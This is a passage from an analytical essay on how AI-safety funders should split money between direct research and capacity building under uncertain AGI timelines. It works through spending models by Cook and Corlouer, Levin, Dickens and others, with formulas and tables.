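MacAskill and Taylor acknowledged a serious counterargument to the claim about control. Current models gain a good understanding of human values from human writing, and developers can build on it in later training. A new paradigm might produce systems that learned mainly by winning games or reaching goals, and these could be much harder to align. MacAskill and Taylor still expected lower risk on longer timelines. But their late case includes slower progress with current methods, whereas in a two-branch belief, late arrival almost by definition means a new paradigm. The counterargument is therefore stronger for the funder in this example than for most of their readers.

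### Whether to take a master's degree

Levin applied leverage to a career decision. A student could take a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make the student's work 40% more effective each year from graduation until the end of 2036, after which the rest of the student's record would matter more.

If the student plans around a single date, such as the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. If the student uses a probability distribution instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead, because some of the probability lies after 2033.

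Levin then replaced the arrival of transformative AI with decision importance, the share of the most important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. Some of these decisions will come after powerful AI exists, because people will still have to decide how to use and control it. Levin broadly adopted Greenblatt's forecasts, which gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Greenblatt nevertheless placed 40% of decision importance after 2036.

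The last step multiplies each period's importance by the leverage that work has in it and scales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The first three rows are enough to judge the degree. On decision importance alone, the student gives up the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45 points in the next two periods, which is 18, so taking the degree is slightly better. After the adjustment, the student gives up 44 points and gains 40% of 43, or about 17, so taking the degree is much worse. It would have to double the student's yearly effect to break even.

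The multipliers are the weakest part of this calculation. Levin took them from the median answers to "a slightly different question" in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving in 2024, and said they could be completely wrong in either direction. But the conclusion would hold even if the early multiplier were well below 3. The student gives up 15 points times that multiplier and gains 18, so the degree is the worse choice whenever the multiplier is above 1.2. The multiplier of 1/3 for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the result, because the degree makes no difference by then.

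The arguments about neglectedness and tractability easily support an early multiplier just above 1, but it is harder to defend the assumption that a new graduate in an entry-level job can make full use of it. Levin assumes the student has the same effect from the first day onward, but a junior official may spend most of 2027 learning how the office works. If the first two years were only a third as productive as later ones, and the degree removed that slow start, getting the degree would again be slightly better.

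A 40% improvement is also small compared with what some slow projects offer. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that even a 50% discount for the chance of AI arriving first matters little if a five-year project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. Higher leverage now increases the benefit a slow project needs, but a large enough benefit can still justify it. If work now has three times the leverage of work in five years, and the slow project has an 80% chance of finishing in time, it needs 3/0.8, or 3.75, times the benefit of immediate work before these adjustments. If its results came after 2036, with a multiplier of 1/3 and the same chance of success, it would need more than 11 times the benefit. A new research field might produce that much, but a master's degree does not.

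Levin thought the field's current allocation might already be close to what the adjusted shares imply, and did not conclude that everyone should rush into immediate work.

### Applying the three estimates to one funder

The estimates measure different parts of the same decision.

| Estimate | What it counts | What it leaves out | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Probability, relevance of present work, past and total effort | Differences in how good the future is | Slower diminishing returns, or new figures for past effort |
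| MacAskill and Taylor | Value of the future and chance of avoiding takeover | Probability of each date, and any figure for achievable risk reduction | Small changes in the guesses about values and reflection |
| Levin | When decisions happen, leverage, and the cost of delay | Falling returns within a period, and differences in how good the future is | An early multiplier below 1.2 |

The funder who puts 40% on early arrival and 60% on arrival decades later has a probability ratio of 0.67. With Cotton-Barratt's other medians, direct work on early AI is worth 10 times as much as on late AI, and growth in early-focused work is worth twice as much as in late-focused work. At the median relevance, direct work on early AI is worth more under all five estimates of total effort. The growth result is fragile, because it reverses if past later-focused work is less than 1.5 times as large as early-focused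 work, and by now it may well be smaller.

Cotton-Barratt left out the value of the future, so MacAskill and Taylor's figures can be added to this. With 2027 and 2045 as the two dates, these figures raise the factor of 10 to between 10 and 13 for work against takeover. This correction is small compared with the factor of 20 between estimates of total effort. Without any estimate of effort, their figures imply that the funder should prefer the early branch if the same money can reduce takeover risk at least 1.1 to 1.4 times as much there as in the late branch.

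Levin's multipliers cannot be included in the same way. They already reflect neglectedness and tractability, so multiplying them by Cotton-Barratt's ratios would count the same advantages twice. Used alone, with 3 for the early branch and 1/3 for the late one, they make early work six times as valuable. Even that is too high on Levin's own reasoning, because if AI arrived in 2028, people would still make many of the important decisions in the years afterward.

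So if the $10 million could pay only for direct research, nearly all of these figures would support putting the next dollar into research on early-arriving AI. The funder could instead train people. The case for that depends on the 4.5-fold advantage for growth, which disappears if four fifths of the boost fades before a late-arriving AI appears. Records of how many past trainees still work on AI safety five or ten years later could give a funder some evidence of how much fades.

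## Models that grow capacity first and spend it later

Real organisations can train people this year and move them into alignment research later, but a model that divides the budget only once leaves out this option. A funder with this option has to choose a plan for every year ahead. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated such plans with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. They assumed that a single funder controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk.

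### Money, research and influence

Their main model follows three stocks. Money, M, earns a return r, and each year the funder spends x₁ of it on research and x₂ on influence. Research, R, consists of technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence, I, is the community's control over how companies and governments develop AGI. With Cook's guesses for the constants, and a prime for the change per year, the equations are

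M′ = r·M − x₁ − x₂

R′ = x₁^0.3 − 0.03·R

I′ = c·x₂^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

Returns diminish quickly within a year, so doubling a year's research spending raises that year's output by only 23% (2^0.3 is 1.23). Completed research loses 3% of its value a year. Influence halves in under three years, because the companies where the community has friends may fall behind. The factor c shrinks as more groups compete to influence AI developers. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and might eventually buy only 2% as much.

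Research and influence combine into preparedness, Y:

Y = (0.6·R^ρ + 0.4·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at very negative values the scarcer one limits everything. Cook chose 0.3. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at date t is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that date:

Q(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−l·(Y − Y₀)))

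Here l sets how steep the curve is, and Y₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−d·t) dt

This formula multiplies the probability density of arrival at each possible date, p(t), by the chance that things go well, and adds up the results. The last factor discounts later successes by d = 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first, so a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

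A plan that maximises U already accounts for what the funder learns as years pass without AGI. If five years pass without it, those years drop out of the integral and the remaining dates keep their relative weights, so the rest of the plan is still optimal. The funder needs a new plan only after learning something else, such as how fast AI systems are improving.

Cook and Corlouer solved the equations for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the approximate share of capital the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

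| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A harder problem raises the best spending rate when AGI is near and lowers it when AGI is far off. A funder with a hard problem and decades to spare does best to save until it can spend enough to reach the steep part of the success curve. In 2022 the community was spending at most 3% a year, less than any figure in the table.

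Even if we accept the model, its figures are rough. Cook and Corlouer give the rate for the hard case with a 2050 median as 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different passages. In their summary, they estimate the gain over the community's likely spending at 15–50%, but the gains over a constant 4% a year in their table range from 1.55% to 39.3%.

These rates also don't determine how to divide money between alignment research and training. Trained researchers are part of R, so the model treats a training grant as spending and compares it with leaving the money in the bank.

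### Capacity that grows and direct work that goes stale

A second model, in Cook and Corlouer's appendix, represents the choice between direct work and capacity building much more closely. Capacity, K, includes people, skills, trust and general understanding of the problem as well as money. The funder can let capacity grow or use it up at a rate x to produce direct work, C, such as safety measures for current systems or favours from policymakers. Cook and Corlouer call using up capacity in this way "crunching".

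K′ = r·K − x

C′ = c·x^0.3 − 0.5·C

Capacity grows by 40% a year at first, slowing towards 20%. Direct work loses value quickly, with 61% of it still useful after one year, 8% after five and less than 1% after ten. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of C alone, so capacity still unused when AGI arrives contributes nothing.

For a median AI timeline of 2030, the best plan uses 5–10% of capacity a year on direct work. For 2040 or 2050, it uses very little at first, up to about 3% a year. If the community used 7.5% a year, its capacity would still grow about three and a half times in five years, compared with about five times if it did no direct work.

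These percentages understate the direct work done. Because of the exponent 0.3, using 5% of capacity in a year produces 41% as much direct work as using all of it. The exponent also guarantees some direct work every year, since the return on the first tiny amount of capacity used is almost unlimited. The model therefore can't show whether a funder should ever stop direct work completely, only how much to do given Cook's guess at how fast returns diminish.

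Capacity use peaks after the most likely year for AGI because capacity is still growing faster than the yearly chance of AGI is falling. If capacity grows by 30% a year and the yearly chance of AGI falls by 5%, a unit saved for another year is worth about 1.24 times as much (1.3 × 0.95), as long as extra direct work is still equally useful.

That makes growth one of the most important guesses, and Cook's is high. Cook assumes capacity will multiply by about 17 over ten years, nearly twice the top of the range that Forethought's estimate implies. Slower growth would weaken the case for waiting.

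The case for waiting also depends on direct work losing value over time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studied how an AI company should divide its computing power over the 18 months in which its models go from automating programming to outperforming top experts. In Gan's model, safety research produces lasting knowledge that lowers the danger in every later month, so earlier research reduces the danger for longer. If the company takes the extra computing power from its customers, the best plan puts more of it into safety near the start. In the baseline scenario, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

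The scenario assumes the 75% rather than estimating it, but the contrast in timing is still useful. Gan spreads the danger over the whole period, while Cook and Corlouer make the outcome depend entirely on preparedness when AGI arrives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a related model, including a case where safety research becomes more productive over time, which would be a reason to do some of it later.

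Whether alignment research belongs in K or C is partly a matter of judgement. A safety test for one company's current model quickly becomes outdated, but the people who design it gain lasting skills. In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) acknowledged that many kinds of direct work may also build capacity. Work that does both deserves more than the model's 5–10% for work whose value only decays.

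### Dickens's simpler model

Michael Dickens found lower spending rates with the model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*. In the model, a group of donors decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will come or how much research will be enough. Everyone dies if AGI comes before the donors have funded enough research. Otherwise, the benefit is the logarithm of the money they have left.

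With a median AI timeline of 2050, donors following the best plan spend at most about 3% of their capital a year. If the median is ten years away, they spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. If it is a century away, they spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Dickens's donors spend less partly because money is still useful to them after AGI arrives. In an earlier draft that left this out, they spent a much larger share. They can also turn any amount of money into research at once. The model has no penalty for doing all the research in a few decades, so the plan can include decades with no research, which is impossible under Cook and Corlouer's curves.

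A reader asked Dickens what the model would imply for allocating people instead of money. Dickens tried a 20% yearly return on capacity building, a median AGI date of 2050 and a starting capacity equal to 1% of what the problem requires. The best plan was to do only capacity building until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Dickens was unsure this was the right way to adapt the model, but the result is consistent with Cook and Corlouer's view that direct work should start small if AGI is probably decades away.

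### When the best plan bets against the median

A funder who expects AGI around 2030 might still save most of its money for later because it thinks nobody can do much if AGI arrives early. Cook and Corlouer found that, in the main model, this strategy is only occasionally worthwhile, and only if several conditions hold together. The chance of success must be very low now but rise steeply once the community reaches a level of preparedness that it could achieve within a few decades. The discount rate must be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much.

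Their example has a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrives immediately, a discount rate of 0.5%, and research that can largely replace influence. The starting point matters so much because the slope of the success curve is l·Q·(1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success. A little extra preparedness therefore raises that chance 250 times as much when it is 50% as when it is 0.1%. In the medium case, which starts at 10%, the ratio is only 2.8, and early preparedness is useful enough that the funder rarely gains by giving it up.

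The opposite bet is to spend quickly even though the median AGI forecast is 2050. This is justified if the discount rate is very high, or if research can't replace influence and influence either fades fast or soon becomes expensive. If governments and large companies will soon compete for influence over AI developers, a funder should buy that influence before they do, even if AGI is probably decades away. Cook and Corlouer wanted more research on this bet because the chance to make it would not last.

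Both bets depend on prices and on the shape of the success curve. A funder could therefore reasonably act as if AGI were near while believing it probably isn't, but should be able to say which price is about to rise.

### Mixing a short and a medium timeline

The timelines so far have been single curves. Cook's December 2022 follow-up mixed two, a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a median of 2039. Cook suggested that they could represent "scale is all you need" and "we need more difficult insights", which are the two branches of this question. They could also represent a person's own impression and the view of other forecasters.

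The table gives the dates by which the mixture reaches 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Weight on the short timeline | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

Moving from complete confidence in the short timeline to an even mixture delays the median by three years and the 75% date by eleven. Putting 25% weight on the short timeline instead of none brings the first quartile forward from 2030 to 2027.

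Cook worked out the best plan for each timeline and then measured how well that plan would do if the other timeline were correct. The results below show U, the discounted probability of success, at medium difficulty.

| Plan | Money model, short correct | Money model, medium correct | Capacity model, short correct | Capacity model, medium correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for short | 0.213 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.148 |
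| Best for medium | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.113 | 0.217 |

In the money model, a funder who wrongly plans for the medium timeline could raise U by 20%, from 0.178 to 0.213, by switching to the right plan. A funder who wrongly plans for the short timeline could raise it by 35%. In the capacity model, the gains are about 18% and 45%. Wrongly planning for the short timeline is the worse mistake in both models because the funder uses up resources that would have grown.

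Cook's summary gives a 40% gain for moving from medium to short and 20% for moving from short to medium. The captions to the results give 20% and 35%, and dividing the values of U confirms them. The captions also fit the analysis's conclusion that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain from better information. The summary probably swaps the two directions, and its 40% may be a loose rounding of 35%. Anyone who has read only the summary will have the wrong idea of which error is worse.

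### Planning with a 40% weight

Cook's four values for each model can also show how someone who is unsure about the timeline should choose between the two plans. If the plan is fixed, its U for a mixture of timelines is the weighted average of its U under each one. With a 40% weight on the short timeline, the medium plan scores 0.174 in the money model and the short plan scores 0.161. In the capacity model, the medium plan scores 0.175 and the short plan scores 0.142. The short plan scores higher only when the weight on the short timeline exceeds 56% in the money model or 77% in the capacity model.

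The best plan for the mixture would do at least as well as either of these, but no better than a funder who knows in advance which timeline is correct. With that knowledge, a funder who starts at 40% would average 0.188 in the money model and 0.184 in the capacity model. So, at this weight, a blended plan could improve on the medium plan by at most 8% in the money model and 5% in the capacity model.

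The medium plan does this well partly because the medium timeline includes a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, so planning for it already involves a good deal of preparation for early arrival. A plan for a truly late branch, with AGI in the 2050s, would do much worse if AGI came in 2027, so the imaginary funder with 60% on "decades later" can't use these figures to justify ignoring the early branch.

Cook found almost no gain from adjusting the plan when the weight moves by less than 10 percentage points, and very little when it moves between 40% and 60%. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so small errors in either direction make almost no difference. If it followed the square exactly, a plan based on a weight 10 points off would lose a hundredth as much as one based on complete confidence in the wrong timeline, or less than 0.5%.

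In the money model, a small increase in the weight on the short timeline can shift spending strongly towards the early years. Two funders with similar weights could therefore have quite different budgets and still achieve nearly the same expected result.

### What a better forecast is worth

The gains of 20–45% apply to someone who was certain and completely wrong. Few people are, and research on timelines rarely gives a definite answer. In Cook's more realistic example, someone starts with a 60% weight on the short timeline. After studying the question, they have an even chance of moving to 80%, a one-in-four chance of moving to 20%, and a one-in-four chance of staying at 60%. The average is still 60%, as it must be, because anyone who expected their estimate to move in one direction should have moved it already.

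If the funder can choose only between the short plan and the medium plan, this study raises expected U by about 4% in the money model and 1% in the capacity model. In the money model, the gain comes when the weight falls to 20% and the funder switches to the medium plan. In the capacity model, it comes when the weight rises to 80%, which is just enough to make the short plan better.

A 4% gain in U is large for a whole field. In Cook and Corlouer's main model, 10% more money raises U by about 5%, so the study would be worth nearly as much as that extra money. If the gain were 1%, the study would be worth about a fifth as much as the money. But it would be unusual for a single study to move an entire field's beliefs by 20 or 40 percentage points, and most forecasts move them far less.

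People who spend two years refining a forecast will have lost two years of direct work if AGI turns out to be near. Cook modelled this loss very simply and asked readers to treat the model with great caution. Forecasting is most useful to someone whose view could easily change and who is about to make a hard-to-reverse decision, such as using up an organisation's savings.

The community could also gain about as much by correcting its spending as by correcting its timelines. Cook thought the community was spending too little in 2022 even for the medium timeline, so a funder had reason to spend more regardless of how much weight it gave the short timeline.

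### How much depends on guesses

The main model has around 40 inputs. Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". To test how much the inputs mattered, Cook later replaced most of the single values with ranges and looked for spending plans that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% of capital a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are above what the community was spending but well below the 12% and 30% in the medium column of the main results. Cook ran few samples, so even these figures are provisional.

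The fitted timelines distort a two-branch belief. The model takes two dates from the user and fits a lognormal curve, which starts at zero and has a single peak. If 2022 is year zero, the curve for a 2050 median puts about 3% of its probability in the first five years. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance within five years and otherwise expects it to take decades could easily have a median that late. The fitted curve would then remove nearly all of the early branch, along with the reason for early direct work. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that giving more weight to the next few years would raise the initial rate of direct work.

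A gap between the branches would change the plan even more. In the earlier example with a gap, the chance of arrival falls from 8% a year to 0.5%, a factor of 16. Direct work that goes stale within a few years is then worth about a sixteenth as much during most of the gap. With an exponent of 0.3, the best amount to spend on it falls by a factor of 16^(1/0.7), or about 50, if nothing else changes. No single-peaked curve with a long tail produces such a sharp drop. Cook's mixture doesn't either, because the medium timeline fills the years in between.

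Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research by people outside the community, especially over long periods. This omission is harmless if outsiders do little, but the community's own schedule hardly matters if they do a lot. Outsiders probably do a lot in a late branch with decades of work by governments, universities and companies, so the model likely overstates how much saved capacity achieves there.

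The equations are also too complicated to solve exactly, so the computer searches for a good plan and can stop at one that beats all similar plans but not every possible plan. An S-shaped success curve makes this more likely because it can favour concentrating resources on one period, and two very different plans may each be better than anything close to them. If the spending plan jumps suddenly when a reader changes the inputs, the reader can't be sure whether the best plan has changed or the search has stopped in a different place.

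Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a "fire alarm", a short period before AGI arrives in which the funder knows that it is coming, but these results are best ignored because they depend on the unit of money. Spending a tenth of the money over six months raised U by 36%, and spending a fifth over a year raised it by 56%. But research output depends on spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars changes the relative value of spending after the alarm by a factor of about 32. A reviewer pointed out the problem soon after publication. Cook replied that the error doesn't affect the main results, because they assume no spending after an alarm.

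### What has changed since 2022

Four years without AGI should have lowered the weight on Cook's short timeline. Curves fitted to the quartiles put the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 at roughly 45% on the short timeline and 12% on the medium one. Someone who started with equal weights on the two and learned nothing else would now put a little under 40% on the short timeline.

But the Metaculus median date for the first general AI system has moved from 2040, in October 2022, to November 2030. The current range is March 2028 to October 2036. The forecast that Cook used as the medium timeline is now about four years away, as close as the short timeline was when Cook wrote. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues for automated AI researchers is sooner still. For someone who accepts the current Metaculus forecast and Cook's other guesses, the 5–10% of capacity a year that Cook and Corlouer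 gave for a median eight years away is therefore probably too low.

The funding figures are out of date too. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, at least $4 billion of it for AI risk. The total included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published. They also used that total to estimate that the community's money was growing by 21% a year. Without Bankman-Fried, the same calculation gives 6–7%. When they tested a growth rate of 5%, the best spending rate was lower but still above the community's actual rate.

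In the 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*, the head of the funding platform Manifund estimated safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and expected billions in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety soon. Cook and Corlouer's model describes growth through new large donors poorly, because money in the model grows only in proportion to what the community already has. They knew this, but after some preliminary tests they doubted that this limitation would change their advice much.

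It could change the advice now, because donors can foresee the new money. In Chuzeville's scenario, the field spends about 2.2 times as much in 2028 as in 2027. With Cook's exponent of 0.3 for research, the next dollar would achieve only 57% as much in 2028 as in 2027. A donor who waited would have to earn 76% in one year to make up for that drop, whereas Cook and Corlouer assumed a return of about 20%. *We need unhobbled donors* reaches a similar conclusion for 2026, arguing that chances to influence AI policy are disappearing and that good programmes can recruit talented young people now.

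That is an argument against saving money, but not for putting all of it into direct work, because a training grant also spends the money now.

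## Work that helps in both branches and switching when the early window closes

A researcher trained for the 2040s can still help if transformative AI arrives in 2030, and a team that studies today's models may produce people and ideas that are useful under a new paradigm. The simplest allocation formulas omit this overlap and count each kind of work in only one branch.

### How carry-over changes the allocation

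Let a unit of direct work be worth 1 in the early branch and θ in the late branch. A unit of capacity building is worth G in the late branch and, for now, nothing in the early one. If returns are constant and success matters equally in both branches, direct work is worth p + (1 − p)·θ and capacity building is worth (1 − p)·G. Direct work is therefore better when

p > (1 − p)·(G − θ)

The numbers that follow are illustrative. With p = 0.4 and G = 2, capacity building is better if θ is 0, because 0.4 is less than 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. Direct work is better if θ is 1.5, because 0.4 is more than 0.6 × (2 − 1.5), or 0.3. The two options are equally good when θ is about 1.33.

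A θ above 1 means that direct work does more good in the late branch than in the early branch it was meant for. This can happen if research grants also produce researchers, who then train others. Suppose θ = s + k·G, where s is the share of the findings that stay useful and k is how much capacity a research grant builds compared with a training grant of the same size. If 10% of the findings survive, direct work wins only if k is above 0.62, or above 0.85 with fivefold growth instead of twofold. People who defend direct work because it also builds the field are therefore claiming that research grants build it nearly as well as training grants do.

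Capacity building can help in the early branch too. If a unit of it is worth φ there, direct work wins only when

p·(1 − φ) > (1 − p)·(G − θ)

At θ = 1.5, capacity building is again the better choice once φ is above 0.25. A six-month fellowship whose graduates go straight into safety teams might reach that level, but a programme for school pupils almost certainly wouldn't.

With logarithmic returns, and with the funder as the only contributor, the best share for direct work is

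x = p·G/(G − θ) − (1 − p)·φ/(1 − φ)

If neither kind of work carries over, this reduces to x = p, as before. The table shows the best share for p = 0.4 and G = 2.

| Early value of capacity building (φ) | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 53% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

Without carry-over, such a funder always split the budget under logarithmic returns. With carry-over, the funder put everything on one side in five of the twelve cases. Carry-over makes it safer to neglect a branch, because work meant for the other branch partly covers it. Work that helps in both branches is therefore a weaker reason to split the budget than it first appears.

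### What survives a change of methods

In a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt expects work focused on short timelines to transfer "pretty well" to longer ones in most areas, and expects worse transfer in the other direction. That implies a high θ and a low φ, the combination that most favours direct work. But the reply gives no figures or examples. Greenblatt also thinks work focused on short timelines generally does little harm if AI comes late. Another reader disagreed, arguing that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward. Such harm lowers θ and could make it negative.

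Cook and Corlouer guess that 1–30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. If a share f survives for T years and the loss is steady, the yearly rate of decay is

λ = −ln(f)/T

They use a T of 38 years, which gives about 12% a year if 1% survives and 3% if 30% survives, though their page mistakenly gives 12% for both. They also seem to have miscounted the years, since 2050 was 28 years away when they wrote. With 28 years, the rates are about 16% and 4%.

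Their main model uses 3%. At that rate, 43% of the research would survive to 2050, which is above the top of their own range. Some safety research isn't about language models and may last longer, so 3% could still be reasonable for the field as a whole, but it is probably too low for a grant to study one company's current model.

A steady rate also describes a paradigm change poorly. Research on language models might keep most of its value for as long as companies build them, then lose it within a year or two of a switch to something else. For the late branch, the funder needs to know how much of that value survives the switch, and there are few past cases to learn from.

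Training from human feedback is safety research that stayed useful as AI systems changed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI agent and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the agent learned to do what the network predicted people would like. The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. But moving from game-playing agents to language models was a smaller change than a new paradigm would be, since both are neural networks. The method also made language models much better products, so it probably sped up AI development.

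The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's early theory carried over less well. Before neural networks dominated AI, its researchers studied how an agent that reasons by formal proof could trust a more capable successor. Companies now train models on data rather than designing them around such proofs, so this work offers little direct help. Some of the institute's questions have lasted better. Its 2015 paper *Corrigibility* is about how to build an agent that doesn't resist being shut down, and researchers now test language models for that resistance. Two cases can't show how often early research stays useful, but they suggest that a funder who cares about the late branch should prefer general methods and clearly stated problems to detailed studies of a single system.

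Unfinished long-term research may also have some value if AI comes early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that AI systems could take over a research agenda that people had only begun. A reader pointed out that preparing work for AI to finish implies somewhat different priorities from research that people expect to finish themselves. It probably favours precisely stated problems whose answers are easy to check. If AI could finish a quarter of such an agenda in time to matter, φ would be about 0.25 for this kind of work, which is enough to change the answer in the example above.

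### What can wait and what cannot

A funder who can change course later doesn't have to settle the whole question now. One reader of Delaney's post on timelines argued that the field should do work for short timelines first, because it has to happen now, while postponing work for long timelines does little harm. Delaney also thinks it is easier to move from a short-timeline focus to a long-timeline one than the reverse, because if AI arrives late, there is time to make a new plan. Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end.

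The size of that exception matters a great deal. Suppose the funder expects a second $10 million in five years and will spend it all on training if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. Returns are logarithmic, nothing carries over between branches, and a five-year delay divides the value of training by d. The second budget then counts as late work that is already on its way, and the best share of the first budget for direct work is

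x = p·(1 + 1/d)

With p = 0.4, the share is 80% if the delay has no effect. If capacity grows by 17% a year, five years of lost growth make d about 2.2, and the share falls to 58%. If nobody can usefully start the training later, the second budget adds nothing and the share is 40%. A funder whose only money is today's $10 million would have to save some of it to have the same choice.

Expanding an established course probably belongs near the 80% end, because the organisers already have teachers and materials. Founding a field belongs near the other end. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and it took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members. AI governance was one person's idea about ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. Forethought's other examples of slow work include building an AI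 safety community in China, reaching school and university students, and supporting candidates for state office who may later hold more influential posts. It warns that putting off all such work would have drawbacks.

A funder can limit that cost by paying for the slow first stage now and leaving the expansion until later. A small grant can support the founders of a new field for five years, and the funder can decide on the large grant once it knows more. Fixed-term grants and staff with general skills also keep the plan reversible. A spent endowment, or a working relationship damaged to win a quick policy change, is much harder to recover.

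Delaney's point about changing course applies better to people than to money. A researcher who spent five years on current models can start teaching in year six, with more experience than before. But a funder can't recover money it has spent, which is why wrongly planning for early arrival was the worse mistake in Cook's spending models.

### What should trigger a switch

With constant returns, the carry-over formula gives the probability at which the two kinds of work are equally good:

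p* = (G − θ)/(G − θ + 1 − φ)

For G = 2, θ = 1.5 and φ = 0, the break-even probability of early arrival is one third. A funder who puts that probability at 40% should choose direct work, and in theory should switch to capacity building as soon as its estimate falls below 33%. But the two options differ little near that point. At 30%, capacity building is only 4% better, which would hardly justify closing one programme and opening another.

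If a switch wastes 10% of the money, a funder doing direct work should switch only when the probability falls below 23%, and one building capacity should switch only when it rises above 42%. Between these figures, including at 40%, it is best to continue the current work. This wide band also keeps the funder from reacting to every new forecast.

Forecasts have moved enough to make that protection useful. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April model had, mainly because of better modelling of how AI speeds up research and less because of new evidence about AI itself. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over the following three months. A funder who had decided to favour training whenever that date was more than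 three years away would have switched to training at the new year and back in April.

Measurements of AI are steadier than median forecasts, but they can fit both branches. The group's model originally relied on METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Kwa notes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that one setting in the model, which controls how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder, can move the date for automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. There is little data on this setting, so the trend could continue exactly as expected for another year and the funder would still know little more about which branch is true. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also looks at company revenue and at uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the work of people who use it. Uplift in research seems the most useful of these measures because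 it directly affects how soon the next advance will come.

A high test score can also mislead. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports forecasting in August 2025 that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Someone who had treated a 90% score as the sign that transformative AI was close would have seen it years early, even though the large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared.

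Better triggers are based on outcomes that the two branches predict differently. The remaining case for a new paradigm rests mostly on reliability and on work that is hard to grade, so the funder could write down now how well AI should handle a month of messy office work by the end of 2029 if scaling is enough. If AI falls far short, the funder has a reason to shift towards capacity building, and the written forecast makes the shortfall harder to explain away. The funder should also take into account the danger over the next few years, which can rise for a while even as confidence in scaling falls.

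The early window can also close once people have made the most important decisions about AI. Levin's essay, first published on Multiplier, focuses on these decisions. If a government settles the rules for AI companies in 2028, work to influence those rules loses most of its value that year, whether or not transformative AI is near. Technical research may stay urgent for much longer, so the trigger for switching needs to vary by grant.

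### When no clear signal comes

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that anyone should wait for the evidence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. Irving thinks the basic disagreements about AI probably won't be resolved until it is too late to change course, and favours pausing AI development now. Ord also expects the uncertainty about dates to last until events are upon us, when only blunt and hurried responses will be possible.

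Knowing when to switch is a much bigger problem for a funder who starts with capacity building than for one who starts with direct work, because the first needs a warning early enough before transformative AI arrives to move trainees into urgent research. The funder who starts with direct work needs to notice that transformative AI has not arrived, and has years to do so in the late branch.

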